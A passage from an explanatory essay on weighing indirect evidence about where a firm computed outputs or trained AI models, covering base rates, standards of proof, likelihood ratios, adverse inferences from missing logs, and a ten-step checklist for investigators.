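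Choosing the group from which to take the percentage is also difficult. The spectator belongs to the crowd at the rodeo, but perhaps also to a group of people who have never trespassed. Critics of using probability in court raise this difficulty as an objection, while some of its defenders use it to explain why the simple percentage isn't the right answer. The same difficulty arises with witnesses, because a nervous witness who gives many details belongs to two groups with different records of accuracy.

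### "The firm usually computes there, so it computed this output there"

On the high-probability view, this argument can succeed. If the firm runs 80% of its jobs in A and there is nothing else to know, the claim is more likely true than not. But there is usually more to know. The share might be 95% for German customers and only 40% at the busiest hour, and the firm may have no figure for German customers' requests at that hour.

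On Thomson's view the argument normally fails, because the other jobs didn't cause this one to run in A. But whether it fails depends on why the firm usually computes there. If 80% of jobs run in A because a rule sends every request from Germany there, the rule would explain both that figure and where a German customer's answer was computed. If jobs went wherever there was spare capacity, the figure has no such connection to any one answer. An investigator should therefore ask for the routing rule as well as the percentage.

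The sensitivity test gives a similar result. If the firm had computed this answer in B, 80% of its general usage would still be in A, so anyone relying on that figure would still believe the answer was computed in A. A log would probably have recorded B, and the electricity meter and transfer record from the earlier example would probably have shown nothing unusual in A. Indirect evidence can therefore pass this test, although the percentage alone can't.

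Cohen's objection is also stronger for computing than for rodeos, because computing involves so many more cases. A court that applied the 80% figure to each of a million answers would place all of them in A and be wrong about 200,000 of them. If a regulator accepted "we usually process in the EU" as proof for every prompt, a provider would also have no incentive to keep any particular prompt there or to pay to store the logs.

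For training runs, the percentage is often unreliable. A developer that trained four of its last five models in Finland has an 80% record, but five runs are a very small sample. A traditional rule for small samples adds one to the successes and two to the total, which gives 5/7, or 71%. This estimate still assumes the next run is like the others, but developers often choose a site based on where they can get enough chips that year.

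In practice, both sides would often tell an investigator to get the log. They disagree when the log never existed or was lost through nobody's fault. The percentage is then a reasonable basis for an estimate or for deciding where to look next, but a poor one for finding that a particular company did a particular thing, unless the law deliberately accepts the resulting errors.

### How sure different deciders have to be

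Standards of proof can be derived from how bad each kind of mistake is. If wrongly finding against someone is nine times as bad as wrongly letting them off, a court should find against them only when the case against them is more than 90% likely to be true (odds of 9:1). If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. But judges disagree about the figures. Thomson cites a survey in which almost a third of judges equated "beyond a reasonable doubt" with complete certainty, while over two-thirds put it at 95% or less.

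| Decider | What is required | Rough figure | Would "80% of its jobs run there" be enough alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil court | More likely than not | Over 50% | On the numbers, yes, but courts may refuse it |
| US court in some weighty civil cases | Clear and convincing evidence | 75% to 80% | Doubtful |
| Criminal court | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Often put at 90% or 95% | No |
| Data-protection regulator | The company must show that it complied | No agreed figure | No, because it leaves 20% unexplained |
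| Intelligence agency | A judgement with its likelihood and confidence stated | Any | Yes, if labelled as an estimate from usual practice |

These figures apply to the whole claim, which often has several parts. Suppose a claimant shows with 70% probability that certain chips were in Finland, and with 70% probability that those chips did the training. If the two are independent, the probability that both are true is 49%, although each part alone passes the civil test. Philosophers disagree about what a court should do in such a case. With four independent steps, each 80% probable, the probability that all are true falls to 41%, which is one reason to doubt the theory that "delve" came from African annotators.

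When a company has a duty to prove compliance, a regulator can rule against it without proving where its data went. In 2023, in a case about the hacking of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that under the GDPR an organisation holding personal data must prove that its security was appropriate. The GDPR also put the burden of proof on TikTok. A decision against a company on this basis shows that it couldn't account for the data, and it may be wrong to cite the decision later as proof that the data were in a particular country. The same caution applies to the US presumption that a chip supplier knows of a prohibited use.

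**Intelligence agencies.** American agencies state likelihood and confidence separately. Under the directive that sets their analytic standards, "likely" means 55% to 80%, "very likely" 80% to 95% and "almost certain" 95% to 99%. Confidence is high, moderate or low and depends mainly on the quality of the sources. An analyst who knew only that a firm ran 80% of its jobs in A might judge A likely but have low confidence in that judgment, because one good document could change it. The directive bars analysts from putting both terms in one sentence, since readers easily confuse them. "High confidence" is not a percentage and doesn't mean that a court would reach the same conclusion. Outsiders can't assess likelihood or confidence for the claim that DeepSeek trained on Blackwells, because the official gave no source.

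### When missing records count against someone

Courts have long been willing to hold a missing object against the person who should have it. In *Armory v Delamirie*, an English case from 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. When the goldsmith did not produce the stones at the trial, the judge told the jury to assume they were of the best quality that would fit the setting.

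Lawyers call this an adverse inference. Modern English judges treat it largely as common sense. They consider whether the party could have produced the document or witness, whether it has a good explanation, and whether the other side has some evidence on the point. Getty's request for such an inference about Stability's absent executives failed partly on the question of whether they were available. Federal courts in the United States are stricter about drawing the inference from lost electronic records. They may tell a jury to presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. If the party was only careless, a judge can still order other remedies.

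Criminal courts give the accused more protection. American prosecutors may not ask a jury to treat a defendant's refusal to testify as a sign of guilt. English juries may draw conclusions from silence in some circumstances but can't convict on silence alone.

A missing record can matter a lot or not at all, depending on its likelihood ratio. Suppose the firm from the first example can't produce the log for the disputed answer. If it deletes every log after 90 days and nobody asked until the following year, the log would be missing wherever the job ran, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4:1.

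Now suppose that the firm normally keeps its logs for three years and has produced those for every other day that month. For illustration, a firm that had computed the answer in A might lose the log by accident 10% of the time, and one that had computed it in B might lose or withhold it 50% of the time. The missing log is five times as likely if the job ran in B:

- **Before the request:** 4:1 for A, or 80%.
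- **After the firm fails to produce the log:** 4:5, or 44%.

So a suspicious gap can outweigh general usage. The result depends heavily on the invented 10% and 50%, and a firm that runs its systems badly might lose half its logs whatever they contained. A good test is whether the gaps are random or fall where they help the firm most.

It also matters who held the record. If the provider offered its customers logs and the customer never saved them, the missing logs are weak evidence about the provider. A developer that rents its machines may also be unable to make the cloud company hand over its records. If the holder refuses in order to protect other customers' names, the party seeking the record can offer to let an independent expert inspect it in confidence. This offer removes the holder's excuse and is worth making before asking a court to draw conclusions from the refusal.

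### A checklist for an indirect case

1. **Write down the claim.** Give the act, object, machine, period and place. State whether the claim is about one item, at least one item, every item or a share of the total.
2. **List the alternatives.** Include resellers, small regions and machines that nobody has mentioned. If the list may be incomplete, leave some probability for "somewhere else".
3. **Choose the starting odds.** Use the narrowest group that has reliable figures, and find out why the company usually works there. With only a few past cases, use a wide range.
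4. **Estimate two probabilities for each signal.** One is the chance of seeing it if the claim is true, and the other is the chance if the claim is false. Drop any signal for which they are about equal.
5. **Trace each signal to its source.** Count a bill copied from a log, or two articles based on one official, once.
6. **Look for something that the act itself would have changed.** Good examples are a transfer record, a meter reading and a dated message about a fault. Ask whether each would have looked different if the act had happened elsewhere.
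7. **Ask for the missing records early and in writing.** Name the document and the dates, and find out how long the holder normally keeps it. Getty's late allegations show what delay can cost.
8. **Decide what any gap is worth.** Compare how likely it is for an honest holder with how likely it is for one with something to hide.
9. **Multiply, then try to break the result.** Repeat the calculation with the least favourable plausible figures. Also remove the strongest signal and see whether the conclusion survives.
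10. **Compare the result with the standard that applies.** Check who has the burden of proof and whether the law accepts proportions at all. Report the range, the weakest step and the one record that would be most likely to change the answer.
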